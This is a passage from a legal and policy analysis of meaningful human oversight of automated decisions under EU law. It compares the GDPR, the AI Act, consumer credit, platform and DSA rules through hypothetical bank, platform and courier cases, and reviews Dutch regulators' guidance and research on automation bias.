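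The order of information matters because people tend to keep relying on what they see first, an effect called anchoring. If a file opens with the words "potential fraudster", the reviewer reads the rest with that label in mind. Even a neutral order can be unfair. If officials work through a list of people sorted alphabetically by town, someone in Amsterdam is more likely to face an investigation than someone in Zoetermeer.

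To keep reviews from becoming routine, the authority suggests mixing in some people the algorithm did not select, so that the reviewer cannot assume every file has a problem. An organisation can also have her decide some cases without the algorithm, or replace a general risk score with a description such as "risk of burglary". The authority acknowledges that presenting the risk differently may lead to a different decision. Two applicants with identical finances might receive different answers because the bank showed the reviewer a number for one and a sentence for the other.

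Respondents also said that a reviewer may follow the algorithm for one group of people and trust her own judgement for another. This problem would be harder to notice, because her overall record would look balanced even though she judged only one group's cases independently.

### Time and authority

The third part of the guidance is about process. A reviewer has less influence if the software has already reached a conclusion. The draft contrasts an algorithm that labels a pupil a "slacker" with one that gives a person several pieces of information from which to draw a conclusion. Some respondents went further and argued that an algorithm should never present the reviewer with a final decision. That would rule out the usual arrangement in lending, where the software proposes a refusal. The draft, however, accepts that a thorough analysis at the end can still be meaningful.

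It sets no minimum time for a review, because the time needed depends on the decision, but it warns against daily quotas and targets. As an example, it cites a study of moderators at a large social network who had only a few seconds for each post. The researcher concluded that the company employed them partly to give the impression of human agency where there was very little.

Formal authority is not enough either. In one example, a manager receives an automatic alert about an underperforming employee and immediately sees that the system has confused two people, but nobody has told the manager how to correct the record.

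From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers could change the category but rarely did. Their handbook warned that the system recorded every change, and one adviser recalled a trainer telling staff that the ministry would check and that they would "have to explain themselves". The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adds that the advisers had excessive workloads and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

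The Dutch authority answers that an employer should not punish reviewers for mistakes, but it also writes that they may face consequences for incorrect decisions. It presumably means to separate honest errors from carelessness. The draft does not explain how, and an employee deciding whether to overrule a score would want to know.

### Training and monitoring

Governance, the fourth part, is meant to keep responsibility with the organisation. Training should teach reviewers how the result changes when the data change, how often the algorithm is wrong and which groups it flags more often. It should not present the algorithm as better than people or encourage staff to decide in the company's interest, for example to retain customers. The draft cites an Austrian ruling that a company must train and instruct its reviewers so that they do not adopt results uncritically.

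The content of the training probably matters more than its length. According to the EDPS, research shows that people rely less blindly on a system if they see it fail during training. A bank could therefore show new reviewers twenty refusals that its own software got wrong.

After that, the authority recommends checking whether the arrangement works. An organisation can count how often reviewers reject the algorithm's output and how many people complain. It can also insert misleading data or wrong results to see whether reviewers notice, which the draft calls mystery shopping. But employees who know they are being watched may become less willing to question the algorithm, as the Polish advisers did, so the employer has to explain what it is measuring and why.

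### Professionals with fair and unfair advice

The guidance assumes that a reviewer with the right conditions will correct the software's errors. The largest recent European test of that assumption comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and Charisi, 2025) examines human oversight of software that supports lending and hiring decisions.

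The experiment involved 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Some made decisions with an AI system's recommendations and others without. The researchers used two systems, one designed to reduce bias and one not. They also conducted interviews and workshops to supplement the experiment.

The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Centre's unit for behavioural research, reports that participants were just as likely to follow the unfair system as the fair one. Their oversight therefore did not work as a filter. The fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it. Participants also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether or not anyone had stated those interests. This makes the draft's insurance example look realistic.

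In an earlier account, the EU Policy Lab (2024) said the same participants had "largely ignored AI advice". The two accounts are compatible if people seldom followed either system and followed both about equally often. But the advice must have had some effect, since the fair system changed the results.

Human intervention can therefore be meaningful without leading to a good decision. A loan officer who ignores the software and relies on her own judgement has plainly made a human decision, so Article 22 of the GDPR does not prohibit it. Her independence protects applicants from the software's errors, but she may still discriminate just as she did before the bank bought it.

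She is also unlikely to notice from individual files that the software discriminates, since each refusal of a woman can look reasonable by itself. A colleague who compares many results has a better chance of noticing this, as with the system's other faults.

### Expertise and explanations

The EDPS describes two older medical experiments on people with far more training than most loan officers. In one, published in *Radiology* in 2023, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with an AI system that suggested a category for each on a standard scale. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly among radiologists at every level of experience.

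The experiment had only 27 participants, and it measured how doctors respond to a wrong suggestion, not how often a good system would make one. Even so, it suggests that competence is not enough, since the radiologists knew how to read a mammogram and the suggestion still led them away from the correct answer.

In the other experiment, from 2021, 220 clinicians read descriptions of patients and chose antidepressants for them. Some descriptions came with a machine's recommendation and various forms of explanation. The clinicians chose significantly less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with an explanation that was limited but easy to understand.

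This complicates the Dutch advice to show reviewers how the algorithm arrived at its result, which respondents to the consultation supported. Research is divided on whether such explanations reduce over-reliance. The EDPS cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) that suggests they can, and that found people value them most when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and something is at stake. It also cites work by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which explanations increased over-reliance.

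These findings may differ because only some explanations give the reviewer something to check. If the explanation is "Monthly income recorded as EUR 1,800", she can check the figure against the payslips, whereas "Insufficient financial stability" only tells her why she should agree. Software that writes its own reasons could make this problem worse, because a language model can produce a fluent argument for refusing almost any applicant, and a busy employee may find it more persuasive than a bare score. This concern is plausible, but neither medical experiment tested it.

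Field observations also suggest that people rely too readily on a system's results. The Dutch draft cites a British study in which police officers in London trusted live facial recognition about three times as often as was justified. A 2017 paper by Cummings on aviation, which the EDPS cites, found that time pressure can make this over-reliance stronger.

### Deciding before seeing the score

If a suggestion affects a reviewer's judgement, the obvious remedy is to hide it until she has studied the file and recorded her own view. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls this cognitive forcing and proposes using it to test whether a reviewer has enough room for her own judgement. The EDPS reports that some radiology departments encourage doctors to work this way, and considers that it can reduce automation bias.

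The draft also cites an experiment by Green and Chen (2021), who found that people were more likely to judge something a risk when the algorithm's result included a risk score. This suggests that withholding the score would help, but it does not show how much of the benefit remains once the reviewer sees the score and can change her mind.

The main objection is the time required. If a proper assessment takes five minutes, two hundred refusals take more than sixteen hours, and the bank has saved little by buying the software. The bank could instead use the method on ten files each morning, which would take fifty minutes.

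Even a small number of such files would give the bank useful evidence. Suppose the employee's first view differs from the score in forty files over a month, and she changes her mind in thirty-eight. An ordinary log would record only that she agreed with the software in those thirty-eight files. She may have learned something from the score each time, but the bank should read them.

### Why the override rate proves little

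The override rate is the share of reviewed cases in which the person departs from the system's output. It is easy to calculate, and Digital Policy Alert lists it among the measures in the final Dutch guidance. The draft rightly treats it only as a starting point for further investigation.

An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about the officers' independence. It suggests that organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations should presume that the process is automated and design their oversight accordingly. This is advice about design and not an interpretation of the GDPR.

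Two hypothetical banks each use software that proposes 1,000 refusals a month. Bank A has good software and an attentive reviewer, while Bank B has poor software and a passive reviewer. For simplicity, neither reviewer ever overturns a correct refusal.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals proposed | 25 | 200 |
| Share of wrong refusals the reviewer notices | 80% | 10% |
| Refusals overturned | 20 | 20 |
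| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong refusals sent to applicants | 5 | 180 |

The override rate is the software's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the reviewer notices. At Bank A this is 2.5% × 80%, and at Bank B it is 20% × 10%. Both come to 2%, so a supervisor who knew only the override rate could not tell the banks apart, even though Bank B wrongly refuses 36 times as many people.

Now each bank adds fifty files, each with a planted mistake, such as an income that appears on a payslip but not in the software's calculation. If the reviewers work as before, Bank A's reviewer will find about forty of the mistakes and Bank B's about five. The banks can then estimate how often their software is wrong by dividing the override rate on the ordinary files by the share of planted mistakes found. That gives 2.5% for Bank A (2% ÷ 80%) and 20% for Bank B (2% ÷ 10%).

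The banks need both figures. A reviewer who approved 80% of loans at random would also find about forty of the fifty planted mistakes, but her override rate on ordinary files would be about 80% rather than 2%. The banks also need to plant enough files, because with only five, the passive reviewer would still find at least one mistake about 41% of the time and might look better than she is.

The result also depends on which mistakes the bank plants. If they are easier to spot than the real ones, the test overstates the accuracy of both the reviewer and the software. Suppose Bank B's reviewer finds 80% of the planted mistakes, which are missing payslips, but only 10% of the software's actual errors. If the software's true error rate is 20%, the bank would calculate a rate of 2.5%. It should therefore model the planted files on mistakes that customers' complaints have already revealed.

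Planting errors works only where the bank knows the right answer, and Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that this is possible for many decisions. The bank can know that the software left out an income, but not whether a borderline applicant would have repaid. For borderline files, it could have two employees decide separately, as the AI Act requires for biometric matches, and look into their disagreements. The EDPS also suggests this kind of parallel review.

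Security staff already work with planted errors. Threat Image Projection inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals, and screeners learn immediately whether they noticed them. This trains screeners as well as testing them, since people who expect a planted item pay more attention. A bank that copied the method would have to ensure that no planted refusal reached a real customer. It would also be better to use the results to improve workloads and screens before using them to judge employees.

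### Whether oversight excuses bad systems

A bank might pass all these tests while using software it should never have bought. Some critics therefore object to relying on human oversight at all. At a September 2024 event on the subject, co-organised by the EDPS, the researchers Ben Green and Ben Wagner warned that reviewers can take the blame for harm caused by poor design or by the choice to use an algorithm. The Dutch draft summarises their concern by calling human intervention a "band-aid" on an already broken process.

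The EDPS gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. Its providers relied on doctors to catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it. Having an expert present can also reduce the pressure to test a product before selling it, because people assume the expert will notice any defects.

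In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' tax records with the income they had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, so the government could point to human reviewers throughout. But many employees, working under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy, processed the notices without proper review.

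Respondents to the Dutch consultation raised this concern more sharply than any other. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, they warned that involving reviewers can legitimise a system while making it harder to hold anyone to account. They also described "policy washing", in which a political choice becomes hidden in technology and nobody later takes responsibility for it.

An older argument is that human review is an impossible task. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that companies automate a task because the machine does it better, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. The argument is strongest where the person and the machine work from the same data, as when a person watches an automatic control system. It is weaker where the person has information the machine lacks, such as the reason a warehouse employee arrived late. Many errors about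 individuals result from missing information of this kind, and a reviewer with access to the facts can correct them even if the software is better at statistics.

Defenders of oversight can also reply, correctly, that removing the reviewer would not repair Watson or Robodebt. This does not fully answer the critics, who argue that organisations might not have used such systems so readily without a reviewer to point to. Their argument is especially strong for Article 22(1) of the GDPR, because a person's involvement takes the decision outside the ban. It is weaker for the AI Act, where oversight is only one of several duties for high-risk systems.

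A better reply is to make organisations prove that their oversight works. The EDPS describes a proposal by Johann Laux based on "institutionalised distrust", meaning that institutions should plan for error and self-interest, including by the overseers. An organisation would have to justify using the system, publish the results of tests of its human oversight, and accept that people can challenge it in court. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which commented on the Dutch draft, similarly wanted intervention to be "active, informed, empowered, and accountable".

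The Dutch authority's approach to government risk selection, in which software chooses people for closer inspection, shows how this can work. In advice of October 2024, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that public bodies may select people this way without specific legislation, so that an official can then assess them with meaningful human intervention. But the public bodies must first investigate and address the risk of discrimination, and reassess it periodically. In a letter of 8 August 2025, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) listed these conditions and two others: significant effects may follow only after meaningful human intervention, and the selection may not automatically have other significant effects.

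The Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax administration, reported three serious concerns about its own selections. It had not sufficiently shown that its criteria were objective and lawful, and it did not regularly research possible discrimination. Human intervention after a selection was also sometimes missing or not yet demonstrated, which is the only one of the three concerns that better reviewers would have resolved.

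## Where the laws give different answers to the same case

A hypothetical bank receives 10,000 loan applications a month. Its scoring software marks 3,000 for refusal, and the bank approves the other 7,000 automatically. Two employees review the 3,000 before any refusal goes out. Each has 140 hours a month for this work, which gives them an average of 5.6 minutes per file. They overturn 30 refusals, and the bank sends the other 2,970, including one to the woman whose second income the software missed.

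### The same refusal under three laws

Under the GDPR, the refusals fall outside the ban if the two employees really decided them. Neither the average of 5.6 minutes per application nor the 1% override rate shows whether they did. With that average, they could be skimming every file, or they could be sensibly spending two minutes on each of about 2,170 hopeless applications and fifteen on each of the other 830.

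The answer also depends on which test applies. If the "draws strongly" test from *SCHUFA* covers a bank's own staff, following the score in 99% of cases probably makes the refusals automated. Under the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's approach to Uber, the bank could still win by showing what its employees did. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warned the Dutch tax administration in its *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025) that time pressure or an unclear system can hinder an employee so much that the decision may count as solely automated after all. The Amsterdam approach is fairer to a bank whose software is usually right, but this bank would probably lose because it has only its totals to show.

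The 7,000 approvals are also a problem because nobody reviews them. In its *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens explained that Article 22 covers any type of decision that can significantly affect people, even if the result in a particular case is favourable. It relied on the Amsterdam ruling against Ola, which concerned a fraud score that had eventually cleared the drivers. The bank would therefore need one of the GDPR's exceptions for its approvals even if it reviewed every refusal perfectly.

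If the decision to refuse the woman was automated and an exception allows this, she can demand human intervention, give her view, contest the decision and have the logic of the score explained. If no exception applies, the automated refusal is unlawful. If an employee really made the decision, she has no rights under Article 22, although she can still ask for a copy of her data and have an incorrect income corrected. She can take the dispute to the data protection authority or to court.

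Where national law has implemented the Consumer Credit Directive, the applicant can demand an explanation, give her view and request a review, however well the bank's employees did their work. The bank may not have enough staff for these reviews. If one in ten of the 2,970 refused applicants requests one and each takes half an hour, the bank needs about 149 extra hours a month, more than either of its two employees has available. The authority her member state has designated for consumer credit supervises the bank's compliance with these rights.

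The AI Act's oversight duty would apply to the bank from 2 December 2027, unless its system falls under the exemption for older systems. The duty covers the whole system, which produces 10,000 results a month, but the two employees see only 3,000 of them. They would never notice the software approving loans for people who cannot repay them. The bank would also need someone to monitor the approvals, with the power to stop the system. The woman could also seek an explanation under Article 86, though the bank might reply that consumer credit law already gives her a right to one. The financial supervisor would normally oversee the bank's compliance with the AI Act.

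The same 280 hours of work may therefore satisfy the GDPR, make no difference under the Consumer Credit Directive and fall short under the AI Act.

### A removed post and a suspended account

Suppose the two employees work for a social network instead, and its software proposes 3,000 posts for removal. Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply to most of these posts, even if the employees barely look at them, because losing a single post rarely has a significant effect. Under the Digital Services Act, the network must give each user reasons and a right to complain, whether or not a person approved the removal. The employees' work therefore brings the network no benefit under that Act, and the network could save their wages by letting the software remove posts and having people read only the complaints.

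A food delivery platform has less choice, because the Platform Work Directive requires a person to make each decision if the platform's software proposes to suspend 3,000 couriers. The couriers still have the right to written reasons and a review afterwards. But a courier in Berlin cannot yet rely on the directive, and Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover a suspension that an employee really decided.

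The courier could also argue that the rating that put her on the list was itself an automated decision, whoever later suspended her. *Advies over geautomatiseerde selectietechniek* (2024), an opinion by Pels Rijcken, the law firm that acts for the Dutch state, describes an Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruling on Uber's driver ratings that may support her. Uber said that passengers gave the ratings and that it only calculated the average. The court still found that calculating the average significantly affected drivers, because a low average could lead to deactivation.

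| Law | Trigger | Moment of review | Reviewer's power | Duty to explain | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Before the decision, to stay outside the ban; on request afterwards, if an exception applies | To change the decision, according to the 2018 guidelines | Logic of the system, on request | Data protection authority |
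| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing | After the assessment, on request | Not specified; a loan needs a positive assessment | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing | Authority designated by the member state |
| AI Act, Articles 14, 26 and 86 | High-risk system in use | During use | To disregard, override or stop the system | System's role and main elements of the decision, on request | Market surveillance authority |
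| Digital Services Act, Articles 17 and 20 | Removal or another restriction; for complaints, also a refusal to act on a notice | After a complaint | To reverse the platform's decision | Reasons for the restriction and for the answer to the complaint | Commission or Digital Services Coordinator |
| Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | Decision that an automated system took or supported | Before a suspension; again on request | To decide on the suspension; to correct it on review | Written reasons by the day a suspension takes effect | Data protection and other national authorities |

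Few of these differences are strict conflicts, because a company can usually comply with all the laws that apply to it. But compliance with one law is little evidence of compliance with another. The AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the preamble to the Consumer Credit Directive all leave the GDPR intact, and the first two generally do the same for EU consumer protection law. These "without prejudice" clauses preserve people's rights under each law, but they do not settle whether "human intervention" and "human review" mean the same thing.

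### How a better check can remove rights

Employees at a second bank spend half an hour on each refusal and can justify every one. These are human decisions, so the GDPR's rights to human intervention, to give a view and to contest the decision do not apply to them. A competitor that automates its refusals under the contract exception must grant all three rights. Applicants can therefore have fewer rights under the GDPR after a refusal when employees have reviewed their case more thoroughly.

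A reasonable explanation is that Article 22(3) makes up for the lack of a human decision-maker, and an employee has already considered the files of the second bank's applicants. But the employee can judge only what is in the file. If an applicant's second income is missing from it, half an hour of careful reading may lead to the same refusal as the software's calculation. The right to give her view after the decision would let her supply the missing information. A check before the decision does not replace that right unless the bank also asks for her view.

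She also needs to know how well the bank's employees worked before she can tell which rights she has. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, makes a related point about *SCHUFA*, where the Court knew how closely lenders followed the score. If companies don't disclose this, applicants and courts will find it very hard to tell whether a company has breached Article 22.

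The other laws avoid the paradox because their rights apply even when a person took part in the decision. Dutch administrative law similarly lets taxpayers object to an assessment whether an official or a computer made it. The paradox therefore matters most where only the GDPR applies, as with an ordinary phone contract or, for now, the courier in Berlin.

Dutch authorities disagree about whether the check before a decision and the remedy after it should have the same name. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls both "meaningful human intervention" because in each case it asks when the person's involvement is meaningful. According to its *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), the tax administration prefers "meaningful human contribution" for the check before a decision, to distinguish it from people's right to legal protection afterward.

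A common standard of quality makes sense because an employee needs much the same information, time and authority at either stage. But a separate name for the earlier stage would make it harder for a company to argue that its own check had already given the applicant her remedy.

### Two Dutch opinions on automated selection

People can also interpret the same article differently within one country, as happened when the Dutch finance ministry asked for advice on selecting tax returns and benefit applications for a manual check. The tax administration and the benefits agency receive too many to check them all by hand, so software selects which ones an employee will examine. For example, it may select a return that claims mortgage interest for the first time, because first-time claimants often make mistakes.

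Dutch law lets public bodies automate many decisions, but not those based on profiling, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their behaviour. If this selection was itself a significant decision under Article 22 and was based on profiling, it needed a specific law authorising it. According to Çapkurt, no such law existed in any sector.

Pels Rijcken examined ten sample selection criteria in March 2024 and considered eight of them profiling. The other two only compared a claim with a statutory limit or with another agency's records. The firm concluded that selection very likely significantly affects people. Someone selected may have to supply more information and wait longer for a decision. The check also makes it more likely that other irregularities will be found, and it may lead to further checks in later years. The firm relied partly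 on the Amsterdam rulings, in which the court considered what a rating or fraud score might eventually lead to.

The firm also set out the opposing arguments that the authorities may check anyone manually and that the selection does not itself change the amount of tax or benefit. It answered that using a power selectively can still affect the people selected, but stressed that no court had decided the point.

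In October 2024 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In its view, extra effort, a foreseeable routine check and a greater chance that the check will reveal a mistake do not normally affect anyone significantly. The effects become significant if they last, recur or spread, for example if one selection leads to a full check every year or if the agency shares a person's risk label with other authorities. When an official properly checks a selected return, the resulting tax assessment falls outside Article 22.

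The authority also had to consider returns that the software does not select, because the tax administration assesses them without human involvement. It treated the selection and the assessment as separate decisions. The selection is based on profiling but has no significant effect. The assessment has a legal effect but follows the facts supplied by the taxpayer, an employer or a bank, so Dutch law allows the tax administration to automate it. This reasoning requires dividing one procedure in two, whereas in *SCHUFA* the Court took account of how the later decision depended on the earlier score.

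Çapkurt calls the two opinions diametrically opposed and reports that the Dutch government adopted the authority's conclusion in full in December 2024, which meant it did not have to treat all risk profiling by public bodies as unlawful. A member of parliament then asked whether the authority had interpreted the rules less strictly than the Court had in *SCHUFA*. The state secretary replied in the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2025) that there was no sign of this, because the authority also required human involvement to be meaningful. This answers only part of the question, because the two opinions differed mainly on whether selection significantly affects people, and the reply hardly discussed that.

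The authority wrote that a home visit results from an automated decision if, in effect, only the computer decides on it and the official does not know exactly how the selection rule works. Çapkurt also objects to this test, arguing that Article 22 sets no requirement for what the official knows, and that whether a decision is automated depends on how the score influences what the official does.

Çapkurt is right that knowledge is not enough, since an official who understands the rule perfectly may still send an inspector to every address it selects. But knowledge is useful evidence of meaningful intervention, because someone who does not know why the software selected an address can hardly judge whether the reason applies to the people living there.

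Çapkurt applies the test to software that Amsterdam tried out in 2023. The software assessed 1,582 applications for social assistance and selected 408 for investigation. Employees then used a checklist of six questions to decide whether each selected application needed further investigation. Çapkurt considers that Article 22 probably did not cover these decisions, because the employees could use their own judgement. The city abandoned the software because it could not rule out bias.

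Even under its milder reading, the authority asked the tax administration to examine whether human intervention in its selection tools was meaningful. The administration had more than 100 of these tools in 2025 and reported that people intervened in over three quarters of them and did not in nearly 15%. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Beleidsreactie op brief "Verzoek tot het maken van een plan"* (2025), the state secretary accepted the request and added that a specific law would not ultimately solve the problem, because the tools would still have to meet the legal requirements. The administration submitted its plan on time, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026).

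On 11 November 2026 the government sent parliament the authority's report covering 2024 to mid-2026, *Staat van de gegevensbescherming bij de Belastingdienst* (2026). According to Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026), the tax administration failed on ten of the twelve points the authority examined and could not show that its human intervention was meaningful.

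In the example of the invented bank, Pels Rijcken's reasoning means that the software's mark on the woman's file could be an automated decision before either employee opens the file, and that she could demand an explanation of the mark. Under the authority's reasoning, the mark would probably not count as an automated decision if an employee then really decided her case.

### Arguments for one common meaning

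Companies could comply more easily if human involvement meant the same thing throughout EU law. The bank could train its employees to one standard and keep one set of records. In *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) found that many duties in the EU's digital laws are reasonable in isolation but become duplicative, inconsistent or unclear when they apply together. They expect small companies to suffer most. Their main examples are impact assessments, transparency and record-keeping, and the study does not cover consumer credit or platform work, so it supports the argument about human reviewers only by analogy.

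Fairness to the people concerned is a stronger reason. If one employee approves a list of loan refusals without reviewing them, and another does the same with a list of courier suspensions, the borrower and the courier have suffered the same failure. It would be hard to explain to either of them why this counts as human involvement under one law but not under another.

A company could also exploit the different meanings by choosing the least demanding one. The bank's lawyers might point to the Digital Services Act, under which a platform can argue that a team leader supervises answers to complaints by checking a sample of them. They might also cite the directive on financial services sold at a distance, which uses "human intervention" for a person who only explains a product. The lawyers could then argue that human intervention should require no more than this when the bank refuses a loan.

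Supporters can also appeal to the principle that a term in EU law normally has a single meaning throughout the Union, independent of national law. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens applies this principle to the significant effects in Article 22 of the GDPR. But the principle only requires each provision to mean the same thing in every member state, so it allows provisions in different laws to have different meanings. The Court should therefore resolve the disagreement between Dutch and Austrian authorities over who can demand an explanation under the GDPR, but a difference between the GDPR and the AI Act may be deliberate.

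### Arguments against

The Court of Justice interprets a provision by its wording, its context and the purpose of the law that contains it, as it repeated in *SCHUFA*. Article 22 of the GDPR is one of a series of individual rights, while Article 14 of the AI Act is among the design requirements for high-risk systems. The Court would need a good reason to interpret them the same way, especially since the legislature used different words.

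This difference also appears in the French and German texts. The French GDPR refers to *intervention humaine* and the French AI Act to *contrôle humain*. The German GDPR refers to *Eingreifen einer Person* (a person stepping in) and the German AI Act to *menschliche Aufsicht* (human supervision).

Small differences between language versions can still mislead. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens notes that the Dutch version of Article 22 uses *treffen* for the effect on a person, which suggests harm, and considers the English, French and German versions more neutral. The English "affects" is more neutral, but the German *beeinträchtigt* usually also implies harm. All the language versions are equally authentic, so the Court cannot just choose one. Where they differ, it looks to the purpose of the rule.

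These laws differ too much in purpose to share one complete definition of human involvement. If it always meant approving a result, somebody would have to approve every output of every high-risk system. If the power to intervene were always enough, the bank could avoid Article 22 by appointing an analyst who never opened a file. The directive on distance sales creates a similar problem, because a single definition would either require everyone who explains a loan to have the power to grant it, or allow the bank to answer a refused applicant with only an explanation.

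### A common core with additions

The better solution is a common set of requirements for every provision under which a person has to consider an individual case, with additions from each law. The reviewer should have the relevant facts, enough time to consider them, enough understanding of the system to disagree with its output, and the power to change the result or have it changed. The organisation should be able to show that the reviewer used all four. These requirements come mostly from the 2018 GDPR guidelines and the Amsterdam rulings, and they would also suit a moderator or a platform's reviewer.

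The core should describe the quality of the person's work, not only her place in the procedure. Baum and Laux draw a second distinction that helps here, between people who form their own judgement alongside a system and those who think through it, such as a surgeon who sees a patient's organs only as a digital image projected over the body.

A bank employee who reads payslips and then looks at the score is in the first position. If she sees only the income the software extracted from them, she is closer to the second, and she can hardly tell if a payslip is missing. The core should therefore guarantee her access to the original documents, at least when something in the file looks wrong or the applicant disputes it.

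Each law would then add what its purpose requires. Consumer credit law adds an explanation and the borrower's own account of her finances, and platform work law adds a written answer within two weeks. The Digital Services Act adds qualified staff, and the AI Act adds monitoring of the whole system and the power to stop it. A person who only explains a product to customers would fall outside the core, because she has no decision to consider.

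This would not settle every dispute. Çapkurt and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens would probably still disagree about how much weight to give an official's knowledge, and the AI Act's monthly analyst only partly fits the core. But it would prevent the worst form of choosing between readings, because the bank could no longer defend a review in which nobody had looked at the facts by citing a mild rule from another field. One set of records could also be used to answer the question that the laws share, and each supervisor could still ask about its own additional requirements.

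However, a common core would not remove the paradox in the GDPR. It would define when a review is good enough, but under Article 22 such a review would still end the applicant's right to another one. Where no other law gives her that right, only the legislature can add it.

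## How supervisors coordinate their readings

If the bank with two employees and 3,000 proposed refusals a month were Dutch, more than one authority could ask for records of the same employees' work. The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), enforces the GDPR, and the Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) supervises consumer lenders. For the AI Act, Computable reports that Dutch regulators proposed putting the AP in charge of high-risk uses from education to law enforcement, but leaving finance to the AFM and the central bank. A social network would answer to the AP about its users' data, and to the European Commission or the Dutch competition and consumer authority (ACM) about its complaint procedure.

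These authorities can reach different results without contradicting each other, because the laws require different things of the reviewer, but they do conflict if they answer the same question differently. For example, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens might find that an average of 5.6 minutes per file left the employees unable to disagree with the score, while the AFM accepts that they had enough time and support. The bank would then not know whether it had to hire a third employee.

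### The duty to consult

The EU has no general procedure for such disagreements, but its founding treaty contains a duty of "sincere cooperation", which requires member states, including their authorities, to help each other carry out tasks under EU law. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the CJEU explained what this duty means when one authority has to apply a law that another enforces.

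In February 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Facebook's owner from processing certain personal data under its terms of use. The decision relied partly on a breach of the GDPR, a law the Bundeskartellamt does not enforce. Some months earlier it had contacted the German federal, Hamburg and Irish data protection authorities. They did not object, and they confirmed that they were not investigating similar facts.

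The Court held that a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR if it needs that finding to establish an abuse of a dominant position. It must first check whether a data protection authority or the Court has already ruled on the same or similar conduct. If so, it cannot depart from that ruling, though it may draw its own conclusions under competition law. It must consult the data protection authority if it doubts the scope of an earlier decision, if an investigation is under way, or if nobody has investigated and it suspects a breach. The data protection authority must reply within a reasonable time, or the competition authority may continue alone.

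*Addressing the Interplay Between Competition Law and Data Protection Law* (Parona, 2024) describes the judgment as a shift from separating the two fields to treating them as complementary. The same reasoning should cover a financial supervisor or a labour inspectorate, because the Court wrote that the duty binds "the various national authorities involved" when they apply the GDPR. *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, an article in the journal European Papers, suggests that the duty could also apply to the European Commission.

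If the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens had decided that the bank's two employees had no influence on its refusals, the AFM could therefore not treat those refusals as human decisions under the GDPR. But it could still find that the same employees met the AI Act's staffing requirements, because the judgment leaves each authority to interpret its own law. The judgment does not define a "reasonable time", so an overloaded data protection authority may lose its chance to be heard. The EDPB (2026) reports a considerable rise in the number and complexity of complaints, partly because of AI, and says that this strains the authorities' resources.

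### Sharing confidential files

Consultation is of limited use if the authorities cannot share their evidence. The AFM might hold the documentation of the bank's scoring model, which the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens would need to judge whether the employees could have understood the score. At a meeting in Dublin in July 2026, the EDPB called on the Commission to propose a legal basis for regulators in different fields to exchange information, including confidential information. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *EU cross-regulatory info-sharing lacks clear legal basis, EDPB says* that the EDPB wants practical or legislative solutions.

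The gap is narrower in some areas than in others. The Platform Work Directive already requires data protection authorities and the other national authorities to exchange relevant information, including what they learn in inspections, so a courier's case may move between authorities more easily than a borrower's. The explanation accompanying a Dutch bill to implement the Digital Services Act, published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, also has a section on data exchange between the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (the data protection authority) and the ACM (the consumer and markets authority).

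### How data protection authorities settle disputes

Data protection authorities have the strongest tool for coordinating with one another, because the EDPB can overrule any of them. When a company's processing affects people in several member states, the authority in the country of its main establishment leads the case and sends the others a draft decision. Another authority concerned can raise a "relevant and reasoned objection", which must clearly show how significant the draft's risks are, for example to people's fundamental rights. If the lead authority does not accept the objection, the EDPB decides the disputed points, including whether the company broke the law. The lead authority must base its final decision on the EDPB's.

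In *Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board* (2025), the General Court of the European Union confirmed that the Board can order a national authority to widen an investigation, rejecting the Irish authority's argument that it could not.

According to the EDPB, the Dutch fine on Uber resulted from this one-stop-shop procedure. The French drivers who had complained got a decision from the authority responsible for Uber throughout the EU, but only four years after the events ended.

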